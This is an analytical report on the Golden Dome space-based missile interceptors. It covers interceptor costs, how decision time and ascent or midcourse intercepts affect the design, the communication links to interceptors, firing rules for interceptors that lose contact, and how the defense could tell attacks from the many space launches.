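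Mass production could also reduce the cost. SpaceX planned to build and launch 12,000 Starlink satellites for about $3 million per tonne, a tenth or less of the prices that the American Physical Society used. At Starlink's price, the 36,000 interceptors needed to allow 30 seconds of decision time against ten Hwasong-18s would cost about $65 billion, which the United States could afford. The decision time would account for $36 billion of that. The society cautions that no Pentagon program has yet achieved such savings on a whole system, and that commercial builders often accept lower reliability to keep costs low.

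An interceptor is also harder to build than a communications satellite. Stein and colleagues collected prices for comparable hardware. The designers of Brilliant Pebbles promised a unit cost equivalent to $2.7 million to $3.5 million today, or $1.3 million counting only the interceptors and their life jackets. The kill vehicle on the existing ground-based interceptors costs about $60 million, though the military bought only a few. The budget office's estimate of $22 million lies between these, and nobody has built enough orbital interceptors to show which end of the range is closer to the real cost.

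Gen. Guetlein, Golden Dome's director, seems to agree that $22 million is too much. According to Defence Industry Europe's *Pentagon rejects CBO's $1.2 trillion Golden Dome estimate*, he said that CBO's figure for the interceptors would not meet his program's affordability targets and that the Pentagon is pressing companies for cheaper designs. Gen. Chance Saltzman, the head of the Space Force, said in 2025 that he was "pretty convinced" that American industry would solve the technical problems. Neither has published a target price or a decision time, so outsiders can't check whether a cheaper design would also fire automatically.

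### The case for a limited defense

A defense may be worth having even if Russia or China could overwhelm it. In *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, a Heritage Foundation essay, Peters (2026) worries that an enemy losing a conventional war might fire a few missiles at the United States to frighten it into a settlement, hoping the attack was too small to provoke massive retaliation. Peters argues that if the defense could destroy at least a hundred missiles, the enemy would have to launch more than that to be confident of success, and an attack of that size would almost certainly provoke massive retaliation.

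The argument requires only a defense good enough to make a small attack seem not worth the risk. A constellation built for one region also protects against launches from anywhere else in the same band of latitudes, which helps the argument. But stopping a hundred missiles from orbit would take 160,000 interceptors with automatic firing, or 360,000 with 30 seconds to decide, at the American Physical Society's rate for the Hwasong-18. Peters is counting on several layers together, so the orbital one might have to stop only some of the hundred. The Congressional Budget Office's version, with 7,800 interceptors, would handle ten.

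A limited defense also makes decision time more valuable, because the defense would be meant to control escalation, and mistakenly firing at a Russian or Chinese rocket in the middle of a war could escalate it. An officer might need less time, however, because the attack Peters describes would come during a war, when the officer might already expect it.

### Michael Griffin's objection

Michael Griffin, a supporter of missile defense, worked on the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s and ran the Pentagon's research and engineering in the first Trump administration. In March 2025 he endorsed the executive order behind Golden Dome but said that orbital boost-phase interceptors weren't worth the money. In most cases, he said, no shot from space at a rising ICBM has more than about a 1 percent chance of success. Lisa Porter, another former official, added, "This is physics. This is not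 engineering." The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Boost Phase Missile Defense from Space* is a transcript of the online event where they spoke. Defense Daily's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense From Space Almost Impossible, Former Trump Officials Say* also reported their remarks.

Griffin gave no calculation for his 1 percent figure, which can mean two things. If it is the chance that a particular interceptor is within range, it is consistent with the published studies, which suggest an even lower chance. If it takes 1,600 interceptors to keep one within range of a Hwasong-18, each has well under a 0.1 percent chance of being the one that can fire. If Griffin's figure is instead the chance that the whole defense gets a shot, it holds only for a small constellation, because a large enough one always has an interceptor within range.

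Boost-phase defense from orbit is therefore physically possible, but its cost rises steeply with every second between launch and firing. Griffin's long experience is a reason to take seriously his judgment that the cost is too high. He would still put interceptors in space, but would aim them at objects in midcourse. He said about 20 percent of a constellation would pass close enough to fire during the 15 or 20 minutes available in that phase, although the interceptors would again have to tell warheads from decoys.

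## Intercepting after burnout to gain time

In boost-phase defense, the interceptor has to arrive a few seconds before burnout, so time spent deciding leaves it less time to fly. A later intercept, in the ascent phase or early in midcourse, would give the interceptor longer to fly and could give an officer longer to decide. Earlier programs moved toward later intercepts. In 2004 the Pentagon broadened the mission of the Kinetic Energy Interceptor to include the ascent and midcourse phases. The National Research Council remarked in 2012 that boost-phase projects tend to be relabeled "ascent-phase" once "the kinematic realities set in", that is, once engineers work out how far an interceptor can get in the time available.

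### Brilliant Swarms

Booz Allen Hamilton has published enough about Brilliant Swarms for outsiders to assess the idea. Trey Obering, a retired general who ran the Missile Defense Agency from 2004 to 2008, helped present it in March 2025. The company proposed 1,000 to 2,000 satellites, each weighing 40 to 80 kg, at altitudes of 300 to 600 km. It estimated that developing and deploying 2,000 of them would cost $25 billion. Because each satellite would last four or five years, Wright estimates a 20-year cost of $85 billion to $105 billion.

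Booz Allen's web page *Brilliant Swarms for Golden Dome* describes satellites that track and intercept missiles autonomously in the boost, ascent and midcourse phases. The main aim is to hit a missile before the ascent phase ends, before it can deploy warheads or decoys. Battle-management software on the satellites would provide "human-on-the-loop" capabilities, so a person could stop an engagement but would not have to approve it. The page does not specify how much time that person would have to stop one.

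In 2026 the Space Force gave Booz Allen one of its agreements to build a prototype interceptor. Defence Industry Europe's *Booz Allen Hamilton wins contract to develop space-based interceptor prototype* lists boost, midcourse and glide (when hypersonic weapons coast through the upper atmosphere) among the phases these interceptors should work in. The company told Wright that details of the 2025 design might change, so the prototype could be much heavier.

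### What half a minute after burnout buys

Wright tested the design against a solid-fuel missile that burns for 180 seconds and then takes 30 seconds to release its warhead and decoys. A boost-phase interceptor has to hit the missile by 175 seconds, while an ascent-phase interceptor has until 210. In those 35 seconds the missile climbs from about 200 km to the satellites' altitude of 300 km, so the interceptor no longer has to descend to meet it.

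These are his results for 2,000 evenly spaced satellites, the arrangement that asks least of each interceptor:

| Intercept in | No decision time | 30 s of decision time |
|---|---|---|
| Boost phase | 130 s of flight, 855 kg | 100 s of flight, 2,490 kg |
| Ascent phase | 165 s of flight, 500 kg | 135 s of flight, 745 kg |

Thirty seconds of decision time adds 1,635 kg to each satellite if the interceptor must arrive before burnout, but only 245 kg if it can arrive half a minute afterward. An ascent-phase satellite that waits 30 seconds for an officer's decision is lighter than a boost-phase one that fires automatically. By the same formulas, a minute of decision time would require an ascent-phase satellite of about 1,700 kg, still well below the 2,490 kg needed for half a minute in the boost phase.

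Booz Allen's own layout is more demanding because it puts satellites in groups of five to engage several missiles at once, which leaves wide gaps between groups. Each interceptor has to cover up to 950 km instead of 500. For an ascent-phase intercept, the satellite would need a mass of 2,620 kg with automatic firing and 10,900 kg with 30 seconds to decide. For a boost-phase intercept, it would need nearly 20,000 kg with automatic firing, and with 30 seconds to decide, the interceptor couldn't arrive in time. Putting five satellites at every point of the evenly spaced arrangement would avoid the wide gaps but take 10,000 satellites.

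All of these masses are far above 80 kg. If the support satellite adds 40 percent to the interceptor's mass, as Wright assumes, an 80 kg satellite has room for a 57 kg interceptor. His empty kill vehicle weighs 30 kg, which leaves 27 kg. Even if all of that were fuel, with no tanks or casing, it could change the vehicle's speed by less than 1.8 km/s, while the final chase of a boosting missile alone requires 2.5 km/s. A 40 kg satellite could not carry the empty kill vehicle.

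Booz Allen could reasonably reply that an interceptor built only for the later phases needs less maneuvering fuel, because its target is no longer accelerating hard. That might make the interceptor much lighter, but it would then be of little use for boost-phase interception, which the executive order behind Golden Dome specifically asks for.

A later intercept would also increase the coverage of Wright's 240 kg satellites. They are three times as heavy as the largest that Booz Allen proposed, but in the boost phase they cover less than a quarter of the sky at 45 degrees latitude. Extending Wright's calculation to the ascent phase raises the coverage to about half the sky with automatic firing, or a little over a third with 30 seconds of decision time.

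### How soon the warheads leave

The extra time lasts only as long as the missile takes to release what it carries, and the attacker controls that. In 2011 the Defense Science Board collected release times for American and foreign missiles, including both test vehicles and operational weapons. Wright reads its chart as showing that a dozen missiles can release objects within 10 to 20 seconds of burnout. With 30 seconds of decision time, his evenly spaced constellation would then need heavier satellites:

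| Release of warhead and decoys | Interceptor's flight time | Satellite mass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s after burnout | 135 s | 745 kg |
| 20 s after burnout | 125 s | about 930 kg |
| 10 s after burnout | 115 s | about 1,200 kg |
| Before burnout | 100 s | 2,490 kg |

The first and last rows are Wright's, and the middle two follow from his formulas. The last row applies to missiles that release their warheads while the final stage is still burning, so the boost-phase deadline applies again. The defense can't tell in advance which kind of missile it faces, so it would have to plan for an early release.

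A missile with a single warhead does not need a bus. The booster's speed and direction at burnout set the warhead's path, and the booster can release the warhead and decoys immediately. A bus has typically taken up to several minutes to release its warheads, partly because nobody had a reason to make it faster. An attacker who only wants to hit one large area can release several warheads together without aiming each one. The ascent phase therefore offers the most time against large Russian missiles with many warheads and the least against a simple missile from North Korea, though Russia also has the engineers to shorten that time.

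The Defense Science Board studied "early intercept", which its instructions defined as interception between burnout and the release of the last warhead or decoy. It took 100 seconds after burnout as the latest useful time to intercept and noted that this would often be too late. It then examined whether interceptors on land and ships could meet that limit against regional missiles. In its most generous case, four batteries just outside the enemy's borders fired at the moment of burnout, using interceptors nearly 70 percent faster than the board's already fast design. Even then the batteries protected only a small area, and the board called interception before release "not realistically achievable".

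That conclusion doesn't transfer directly to space-based interceptors, which can already be near the missile and can launch before burnout. A 2011 letter to The Washington Times argued that only space-based interceptors could make early intercept work. But the release times apply to any interceptor, wherever it is based.

The Missile Defense Agency (2011) disputed the board's reading in a formal reply. Its director, Lt. Gen. Patrick O'Reilly, pointed out that the same chart showed some missiles releasing their last objects as late as 500 seconds after burnout. He also argued that the threat of an early intercept is useful even when the interceptor arrives too late. Having to release everything quickly makes the attacker's engineering harder. Small errors in the objects' paths have more time to grow, and forward sensors can observe the objects for longer.

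O'Reilly was right that a late hit on a slow bus could still catch some of its warheads. The benefit shrinks if the bus releases decoys first, or if the attacker releases warheads faster, for example by giving each one its own small motor. Forcing an early release mainly helps the midcourse defense, which has to deal with the released objects.

A hit during the ascent phase may also fail to stop the warheads. They already have enough speed to reach the United States, so if the collision destroys only the bus, they will still arrive, though probably not at their intended targets. In the 1984 study that Wright quotes, Carter called the value of attacking the bus "very unclear".

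### Minutes in midcourse, and the decoys

Time is much less of a problem in midcourse. Booz Allen's presenters expected about 15 minutes in which to intercept, roughly half the flight of a long-range missile. An officer could wait for several sensors to confirm the attack, speak to a superior and still leave the interceptor ten minutes. Even a slow interceptor can travel many hundreds of kilometers in that time, which is why Wright thinks very light satellites could be used in midcourse at best. The missile's path is also easier to predict once it is coasting, so the defense can calculate where it will land. The National Academies summary of the 2012 study lists as an advantage of midcourse defense that commanders can assess the attack more fully before committing the first interceptor.

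By then, however, the warhead may be traveling among balloons and debris. Suppose each missile releases one warhead and ten balloons that the defense can't tell apart from it. Michael Griffin estimated that about a fifth of a constellation would pass close enough to fire. At that rate, a thousand satellites could take about 200 shots, enough for 18 missiles if no interceptor failed. With 20 balloons per missile, 200 shots would be enough for only nine missiles.

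Against a single missile without decoys, intercepting after burnout takes far fewer interceptors than boost-phase defense, which needs 1,600 to keep one in range of a Hwasong-18. But decoy balloons are cheap and light, while the defense has to buy five satellites for every additional shot.

Sorting the objects also takes time, but much of it can overlap with the decision, because an officer can judge whether an attack is under way while sensors observe the cloud of objects. Sorting is harder if the defense tries to strike early in midcourse. Wright notes that its sensors would then have observed the objects for less time than those of a ground-based defense, providing less information about which one was the warhead.

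Experts disagree about how well longer observation would work. The National Academies panel proposed tracking the objects for several hundred seconds with high-resolution radar and with the interceptor's own infrared sensor as it approached. It judged that this could sort warheads from decoys well enough to give the United States a reasonable chance of staying ahead of North Korea and Iran. Lamb and Laura Grego of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in 2025 that the Pentagon had made little progress on the problem. The American Physical Society study they led projects that the existing midcourse system will remain unreliable for 15 years against anything beyond the simplest attacks. The panel's optimism depended on better radars and interceptors than the system had at the time, so the two judgments are partly about different defenses.

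### The case for several layers

Supporters expect other defenses to back up the orbital layer. Booz Allen presents its satellites as an outermost layer added to the existing defenses, and in an earlier page, *Brilliant Swarms*, the company promises several shots at a missile between the boost phase and early midcourse. If the first interceptor misses during boost, another could try during ascent, and interceptors could still be launched from the silos in Alaska after that.

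A second chance to intercept can save many interceptors if the defense can see whether the first attempt worked. The Defense Science Board considered a raid of 30 missiles, with interceptors that each had an 85 percent chance of a hit. For a 90 percent chance of stopping every missile, the defense would have to fire three interceptors at each one if it fired them together. If it could fire, check the result and fire again only where needed, it would use an average of 1.6 per missile. But the saving disappears if the defense mistakes even a few percent of live warheads for destroyed ones, and the board knew of no demonstration that anyone could check so accurately. The calculation also assumes that the defense can pick out the warheads.

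For defending the United States, the board found that a forward layer with only a 40 percent chance of a hit could roughly halve the cost of interceptors fired, if each forward interceptor cost a third as much as one in a silo. The board was considering land- and ship-based interceptors, and those in orbit may not have the same price advantage. At Booz Allen's implied price of $10 million per satellite, with a fifth of them in range during midcourse, each available shot costs $50 million. Over 20 years, which would take four sets of satellites, that rises to $200 million. At the time, the Missile Defense Agency estimated the cost of a silo-based interceptor at $70 million.

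The National Academies panel saw advantages in intercepting early in midcourse. A single forward site can protect a large area because the missiles have not yet spread out toward their separate targets, and the defense has time for more shots. But the panel had reservations about making early intercept a strategy. Even in the best cases it examined, the intercept came so late that the defense still had to distinguish warheads from decoys. The panel also warned that the interval before their release could be "vanishingly short".

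Obering argues in *How Satellite Swarms Can Take Down Hypersonics*, a sponsored article, that even an imperfect layer can deter an attacker, who may decide not to launch any missiles without knowing which will get through. Wright answers that an attacker can track the satellites and send the missiles through the gaps between them. Obering's argument is stronger for a midcourse layer, where interceptors have time to reach across the gaps, but the attacker can use decoys in that phase.

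A midcourse layer could still help with the decision to fire. If the boost phase is the only chance to stop a missile, an officer who hesitates for 30 seconds may lose it. With a midcourse layer as a backup, the officer could let a doubtful launch go and still have minutes to respond once its path was clear. That makes it easier to keep a person in the loop for the first shot. But an officer who doubts that the midcourse layer can find the warhead among decoys has a strong reason to fire during boost.

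## Communication links between commanders and orbiting interceptors

An officer who decides to fire during boost still has to get the order to an interceptor on the other side of the world. Radio and laser signals travel at the speed of light, so the distance adds very little delay, but the whole engagement can fail if the link breaks at the wrong moment.

### The path of a message

Suppose North Korea launches a missile, and a warning satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 km up, detects its plume. The satellite sends its data to a ground station, which may be overseas, and the station forwards it through optical fiber to a command center in the United States. Light travels about a third more slowly in fiber than in space. Software calculates the missile's path and proposes an interceptor. The order to fire then goes up to a relay satellite and passes from satellite to satellite across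 the Pacific to the interceptor.

Distance alone causes the following delays, if the relay satellites orbit at about 1,000 km, the altitude that Space Systems Command gives for the military's newest ones:

| Leg | Distance | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Warning satellite to ground station | 36,000 km | 0.12 s |
| Ground station to command center, by fiber | 10,000 km | 0.05 s |
| Command center to first relay satellite | 1,500 km | 0.005 s |
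| Across the Pacific between relay satellites | 11,500 km | 0.04 s |
| Last relay satellite to interceptor | 1,500 km | 0.005 s |
| Total | | 0.22 s |

A relay in geostationary orbit could replace the chain of low satellites, but it would add about 0.2 seconds.

An order of 10,000 bits would take four millionths of a second to send at 2.5 gigabits per second, the rate the military has chosen for its new laser links. Computers along the way add more delay. If ten computers each needed 50 milliseconds to decrypt, check and forward the order, they would add half a second, bringing the total delay to about 0.7 seconds. A constellation of 1,600 interceptors would need only about 30 more to make up for a full second of delay.

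Combining data from several sensors takes longer. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the steps for the Pentagon's newest tracking satellites in *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026). A computer on each satellite picks out possible missiles and records each one's position, brightness and motion across the sensor's view as a two-dimensional track. The satellite sends this track to a ground system run by its manufacturer, which passes it to a central system. The central system merges tracks from satellites at different angles into a three-dimensional track. The Pentagon requires every step to happen in "near real time". The computing is probably fast, but the system has to wait until at least two satellites have followed the missile for long enough.

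Communication adds about one second to the 75 seconds that detection, tracking and a 30-second decision would take for a solid-fuel missile. So distance is not a good reason to leave people out of the decision. A signal's round trip between an interceptor over North Korea and an officer in Colorado would involve only about a tenth of a second of travel time.

### Why an interceptor over Asia needs crosslinks

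A ground station can reach only satellites above its horizon. For an interceptor 300 km up, the station must be within about 1,900 km of the point directly below it. At 600 km, the limit is about 2,700 km. Alaska is about 5,500 km from North Korea, so no station in the United States can directly reach an interceptor over that country.

A ground station in Japan or South Korea could reach interceptors over North Korea, but North Korea could hit it with shorter-range missiles before launching an ICBM. It would also be too far away to reach low interceptors over central Russia or much of western China. An order from the United States therefore has to pass through at least one other satellite over a crosslink, a direct radio or laser link between satellites.

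The Pentagon prefers lasers for most of these links. According to GAO's *Laser Communications* (2025), a laser carries 10 to 40 times as much data as radio, in a beam about 1,000 times narrower. The narrow beam is hard to intercept, and a jammer would have to get into the receiver's narrow field of view. But the beam is also hard to aim, because terminals on two moving satellites must point at each other, find each other's beams and stay locked on. A slight vibration can break the link.

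Satellites following one another around the same orbit keep roughly the same spacing, so they may need to connect only once. Satellites in different orbits move in and out of each other's line of sight, so they have to keep making new links. If an order to fire were delayed ten seconds while a link formed, the defense would need about 400 more interceptors against a single Hwasong-18, the same increase as for ten seconds of decision time. The network therefore needs spare routes that are already connected before the missile launches.

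Clouds can block a laser link between a satellite and the ground. The network can switch to radio or to a ground station under clear skies, but radio is easier to jam.

### The networks in 2026

The Space Development Agency (SDA), which the Pentagon created in 2019, is building a network of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low Earth orbit. Its Tracking Layer watches for missiles, and its Transport Layer relays data. The agency buys satellites in batches called tranches and must replace each batch after about five years. Tranche 1, the first batch meant for operational use, has 126 relay satellites, 28 tracking satellites and four to demonstrate guiding weapons to their targets. The tranche should serve the Indo-Pacific region first, according to Breaking Defense's *SDA hopes to bring satellite laser links into use* (2026).

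The agency launched 42 of the relay satellites in September and October 2025, then paused because of hardware and software faults. The director, Gurpartap Sandhoo, said the agency's models of the satellites' temperatures had been wrong (Federal News Network, *SDA resumes satellite launches after months-long pause*, 2026). In March 2026 he said, "We have not established the mesh network for Tranche 1 yet." A mesh network lets data take whichever route is open, as an order to fire would have to if an enemy disabled some of the satellites.

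A launch on July 16 brought the number of relay satellites to 63, half the planned total. The laser mesh was still "dark and unproven", according to Space Daily's *On July 16, 2026, a Falcon 9 carried 21 more satellites* (2026). In August, Jewett's *SDA Director Says Constellation's Tranche 1 Checkouts Progressing Faster* (2026) reported that tests of the July satellites were going much faster than earlier tests. In March, the Space Development Agency expected Tranche 1 to be ready for early use by early 2027. But full capability requires three tranches, and the agency doesn't plan to start launching the third until 2029, a year after Golden Dome's first deadline.

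GAO mainly criticizes the agency for buying hundreds of satellites before showing that their lasers worked. GAO identified eight laser capabilities that the agency could have tested with a demonstration batch launched in 2023 and 2024. By December 2024, one of the four contractors had demonstrated three of them, another had demonstrated one, and the other two none. No contractor had sent data between satellites in different orbits, which is harder and which a worldwide network depends on. The first contractor to connect two of its own satellites needed about 11 months, partly because engineers had to diagnose faults and send up new software. By then the agency had awarded nearly $10 billion in contracts for the next two tranches.

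The Pentagon replied that the demonstration had met its minimum goal. GAO answered that the agency had lowered the goal. GAO's position is more convincing, since the first 42 satellites of the next tranche later had faults too. SpaceX told GAO that its Starlink constellation, then about 5,000 satellites, already moved data by laser, so the delays don't show that laser networks are impractical. The military's version is harder in some ways because terminals from several manufacturers have to work together, at distances of up to 6,500 km and with military encryption.

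SpaceX is now also building a military constellation, the Space Data Network Backbone, under a $2.29 billion Space Force award. It is meant to keep "sensors and shooters" connected around the world. SpaceX must deliver a working prototype by the end of 2027, according to Space Systems Command's *U.S. Space Force Advances Space Data Network Backbone for Global Warfighter Connectivity*. The Backbone is supposed to work alongside the Transport Layer, whose future is less certain because Congress may dissolve the Space Development Agency into the Space Force, as Novelly (2026) reported in July in *Space Development Agency resumes key satellite launches after delays, watchdog criticisms*.

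The two networks can't yet exchange data. The Space Force is considering 12 or 13 satellites to translate between the Backbone and the Pentagon's other communications and missile-tracking satellites, at a cost of about $1 billion, according to Newsroom America's *Space Force satellites cannot talk to each other* (2026). Five companies have received $2 million each to begin developing them, and $10 million each to show that their systems can exchange data with the Backbone, according to Space Systems Command's *Space Force invests in resilient multi-vendor architecture*. Until the networks can connect, a tracking satellite's data may have to pass through ground systems to reach an interceptor on the other network.

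### Processing the data in orbit

The satellites could also do the command center's work by merging their tracks, choosing an interceptor and sending it the order without routing anything through the ground. Booz Allen's Brilliant Swarms satellites would run battle-management software in orbit. Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) traces the orbital data centers planned for Golden Dome back to Brilliant Pebbles.

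Sending tracking data directly from a satellite to the interceptor would save little time. If the two were 2,000 km apart, the signal would take 0.007 seconds instead of 0.22, and bypassing ground computers might save another half second. Together, these savings would extend the interceptor's reach by about 3 km.

The better argument for processing in orbit is that the defense could keep working if an enemy destroyed a ground station or jammed its link. The satellites could do the calculations and still leave the decision to an officer, sending only a short summary and a request to fire. But satellites that can do everything except approve the shot need a rule for what to do when the officer can't be reached.

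### What jamming can do in a minute

Wright warns that jamming near the launch site could be "highly disruptive" because the interceptors depend so heavily on communication with sensors and with each other. A jammer on the ground has the advantage of being close. From 500 km away, its signal reaches the interceptor 16 times stronger than a signal of equal power from a relay satellite 2,000 km away. Designers can offset this by giving the interceptor an antenna that receives only from above, where the relay satellites are, or by using a laser link.

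A laser terminal on every interceptor would be expensive in a constellation of thousands, and each relay satellite can hold only a few terminals. The last leg, from relay to interceptor, may therefore have to be a radio broadcast, unless the interceptors pass messages to one another. Course corrections after firing would probably also have to go by radio, because a rocket accelerating at 10 g would shake too much to hold a laser link.

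An attacker could open large gaps in the defense by jamming the signal for one minute. If the order to fire at a rising Hwasong-18 arrives 30 seconds late, the area each interceptor can cover falls by half. If it arrives 60 seconds late, only about a sixth of the original area is left.

### What an interceptor should do when it loses contact

The simplest rule for an interceptor that loses contact with its commanders is to hold fire. No interceptor would then shoot without a current order, so a failed computer or a solar storm could not start a fight. But an attacker who knew the rule could try to keep the interceptors from firing by jamming the links that carry their orders.

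The opposite rule lets an interceptor fire on its own when it receives no signal. Jamming would then do little to help an attacker, but every ordinary fault would leave some interceptors under the sole control of their software. If each interceptor in a constellation of 7,800 were out of contact 1 percent of the time, about 78 would be in that state at any moment. An enemy could also exploit the rule by jamming the link and launching a harmless rocket, perhaps to use up interceptors or to provoke an American attack on a peaceful launch.

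A human on the loop gives no protection during a communications outage, because the officer's order to cancel can't reach the interceptor and the system becomes fully automatic. With a human in the loop, who must approve each shot, the same outage prevents the interceptor from firing.

Time-limited permission is a compromise. In a crisis, a commander would authorize interceptors to fire at missiles rising from a particular area until a stated time, and would renew the permission for as long as the crisis lasted. An interceptor that lost contact could still fire until its permission expired. The crews of the Kinetic Energy Interceptor would have had similar advance authority.

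The time an interceptor spends in view of the launch site suggests how long its permission to fire should last. A jammer at the site can affect the interceptor only while the interceptor is above the horizon, which is at most about nine minutes at an altitude of 300 km and 13 minutes at 600 km. Permission sent just before the interceptor came into view, and lasting 10 to 15 minutes, would cover the whole pass, so local jamming could no longer stop the interceptor from firing. An attacker would have to jam the network over a much larger area and for longer, which would itself be a warning.

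However, the commander might not be able to withdraw the permission during those minutes. If the two governments agreed to a truce, or North Korea announced a satellite launch, the news might not reach some interceptors in time. Stricter firing conditions during an outage would reduce the danger. For example, an isolated interceptor could require confirmation from a neighboring satellite, or fire only if it detected at least two missiles rising together. The second condition would avoid most mistaken shots at single space launches, but would let a single ICBM through.

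Another option is to fire first and let the officer call the interceptor off in flight. An interceptor launched at 45 seconds toward a Hwasong-18 may not hit it until 165 seconds. If the interceptor could accept a cancel order until ten seconds before impact, the officer would have 110 seconds to decide, with no loss of reach. The order would only need to make the kill vehicle stop steering, since it would then usually miss an accelerating missile.

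This would be much cheaper than gaining the same time with more interceptors, but each false alarm would waste an interceptor, worth $22 million by the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, and leave a temporary gap. The country that launched the rocket might also see the interceptor and not know that someone intended to cancel it. Designers still have to choose what the interceptor does if it loses contact in flight, because jamming would remove the officer's veto if the interceptor carries on and protect the missile if it turns away.

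All of these rules need software that lets an interceptor operate alone, which has already proved difficult to develop for unarmed satellites. Raytheon won a contract in 2023 to build seven tracking satellites and asked to end it the same year. Its representatives told GAO that they had underestimated the work, including the software a satellite needs to operate without ground control when it loses its network connection.

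The rule Golden Dome will use isn't publicly known. Guetlein discusses the design only in classified briefings, partly because hackers began attacking the program's contractors two days after his confirmation in July 2025, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Czar Charts Two-Year Plan Focused on Command and Control, Interceptors*. In January 2026 he hoped to connect interceptors to the command-and-control system by summer 2027, so engineers may have to choose at least a provisional rule soon.

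Permission to fire that lasts 10 to 15 minutes, with the ability to cancel in flight whenever the link works, looks like the best of these compromises for a crisis that leaders can see coming. It helps much less against a surprise attack. Commanders would have to renew the permission every few minutes all year round to be ready for one, and an interceptor that lost contact on an ordinary day would still be allowed to fire.

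## Telling an attack from a space launch, a test or an accident

A rocket leaves for orbit almost every day. Interceptors with standing permission to fire would pass over many of these launches, and the defense would have to judge each one within seconds. The American Physical Society warned when it announced its 2003 study that defenders might have to decide whether to fire before they knew if a rocket was a space mission or an attack, according to SpaceWar's *Missile Defense Strategy Not Feasible Warns American Physical Society Study*.

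### What the first minute shows

At 45 seconds, when the defense has its first firing solution, the rocket's first stage is still burning, and the same first stage can often launch either a warhead or a satellite. The Minotaur IV, an American satellite launcher, uses the three main stages of retired MX missiles. While those stages burn, a warning satellite would detect much the same plume from a Minotaur IV as from an MX. In April 2020, Iran put a satellite into orbit with the Qased, a three-stage rocket that the American Physical Society thinks Iran could probably turn into a long-range missile.

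Most differences between a space launcher and a missile appear too late for a boost-phase intercept. A satellite in low orbit must reach about 7.8 km/s, while a missile with a range of 10,000 km must reach about 7.2 km/s. A launcher typically takes eight or nine minutes to reach orbit, so a rocket still burning after six minutes is probably not an ICBM. But an interceptor would have to hit a Hwasong-18 within three minutes of its launch to be useful. The largest launchers may be identifiable sooner because their plumes are much brighter than an ICBM's. Small solid-fuel launchers are the hardest to distinguish from missiles.

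A missile test uses the same missile as an attack, usually with a dummy warhead. North Korea has tested its ICBMs by firing them steeply upward so that they come down near Japan. An ordinary attack also begins with a steep climb, so the two paths take time to diverge. A decoy booster is meant to look like an attack for as long as possible.

Barton and colleagues concluded that in many cases the defense would have to shoot at every rocket not identified as harmless before launch. Most of the work of identifying peaceful launches therefore has to be done before ignition.

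### How often rockets go up

The astronomer Jonathan McDowell counted 329 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, a record. Starlust's *2025 marked a record-breaking year for global space launches* gives his figures by country:

| Country | Orbital launch attempts, 2025 |
|---|---|
| United States | 181 |
| China | 92 |
| Russia | 17 |
| New Zealand | 17 |
| Europe | 8 |
| India | 5 |
| Japan | 4 |
| South Korea | 2 |
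| Iran, Israel and Australia | 1 each |

BryceTech's *Global Orbital Space Launches* gives a slightly lower total of 325. It attributes 193 launches to the United States, partly because it counts Rocket Lab, which launches from New Zealand, as an American company.

The pace in 2026 has been similar. Dexter (2026), in *В августе 2026 года ракеты стартовали почти каждый день*, reported 205 launches by the end of August, a rate of just over 300 a year. McDowell's running count, in *Satellite statistics* on Jonathan's Space Pages, later reached 226, of which 121 were American.

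Long-range missile tests are much rarer than space launches. They are also harder to count, because governments don't announce all of them. For part of 2025, Jonathan's Space Pages listed 23 known suborbital launches, 14 of them American, without saying how many were long-range missiles. The United States announced that it fired three Minuteman IIIs and four submarine-launched Tridents in 2025. Russia announced one Yars and one submarine-launched missile, and India announced one Agni-5, whose range is close to an ICBM's. China and North Korea announced no ICBM flights. That makes about ten announced tests, compared with more than 300 space launches.

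Even a small error rate matters with this many launches. The following example is hypothetical, since nobody has published an error rate for such a system. Suppose there are 300 launches a year and the defense has a one-in-a-thousand chance of wrongly engaging each one:

300 × 0.001 = 0.3 wrongful shots a year

The defense would shoot at a harmless rocket about once every three years. The chance of at least one such mistake within ten years would be 95 percent. Reducing the rate to one per century would require the system to make no more than one mistake in 30,000 launches.

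Suppose also that a real attack comes once a century and that the system always recognizes it. Over that century, the system would fire at 30 harmless rockets and one real attack. An officer who saw it preparing to fire, and knew nothing else, should put the chance of a real attack at only about 3 percent.

The example overstates the risk in one respect, because the defense could easily ignore most launches. Its software could be set never to fire at a rocket rising from Florida, New Zealand or Japan. China, Russia and Iran together made 110 attempts to reach orbit in 2025, a third of the total. At that launch rate and the same error rate, the defense would fire wrongly about once every nine years. North Korea made no attempts, so a defense that could fire only at rockets from North Korea would have had no satellite launches to misjudge. The problem comes mainly from trying to cover Russia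 and China too, as the executive order behind Golden Dome requires.

### Launch sites and headings

Satellites can locate a launch to within a few hundred meters, and most space rockets leave from a few well-known places. A rocket from a silo field is almost certainly a missile, but a launch from a spaceport is harder to identify because some spaceports are also missile test sites. Russia fires ICBMs from Plesetsk, in the north of the country, and the United States fires them from Vandenberg in California, where SpaceX launches satellites.

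Mobile launchers make launch location an even less reliable clue. Russia, China and North Korea all have truck-launched ICBMs, which they can fire from places where nobody has launched a rocket before. China also launches satellites from trucks and from ships at sea. A rocket from an unfamiliar place could therefore be either a mobile ICBM or a small commercial rocket carrying a satellite.

The rocket's heading is more useful, and is sometimes enough to distinguish a space launch from an attack. China's crewed flights leave Jiuquan, in the Gobi Desert, almost due east. The shortest path from there to Los Angeles starts about 31 degrees east of north, and the path to Honolulu about 66 degrees. Even with the 7-degree error of the first firing solution, the defense could tell that a rocket flying due east wasn't on the direct route to either city. North Korea's recent satellite launches have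 gone south over the Yellow Sea, while the direct routes from North Korea to American cities go north or northeast.

Russian launches are harder to tell apart. Many imaging satellites use a near-polar orbit, and a rocket bound for that orbit from Plesetsk heads about 18 degrees west of north. The shortest path from Plesetsk to Los Angeles starts at almost exactly the same angle. (These angles are calculated from the sites' coordinates and ignore the small effect of the Earth's rotation.) The defense couldn't distinguish the two by heading, so it would need another reason to hold fire.

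An attacker could also launch a missile in a harmless direction and turn it later, or send a warhead most of the way around the Earth on a partial orbit so that it approaches the United States from the south. The American Physical Society lists such weapons among those Russia or China may use to get around American defenses. Software that ignored every rocket flying south would ignore these too.

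### Advance notice

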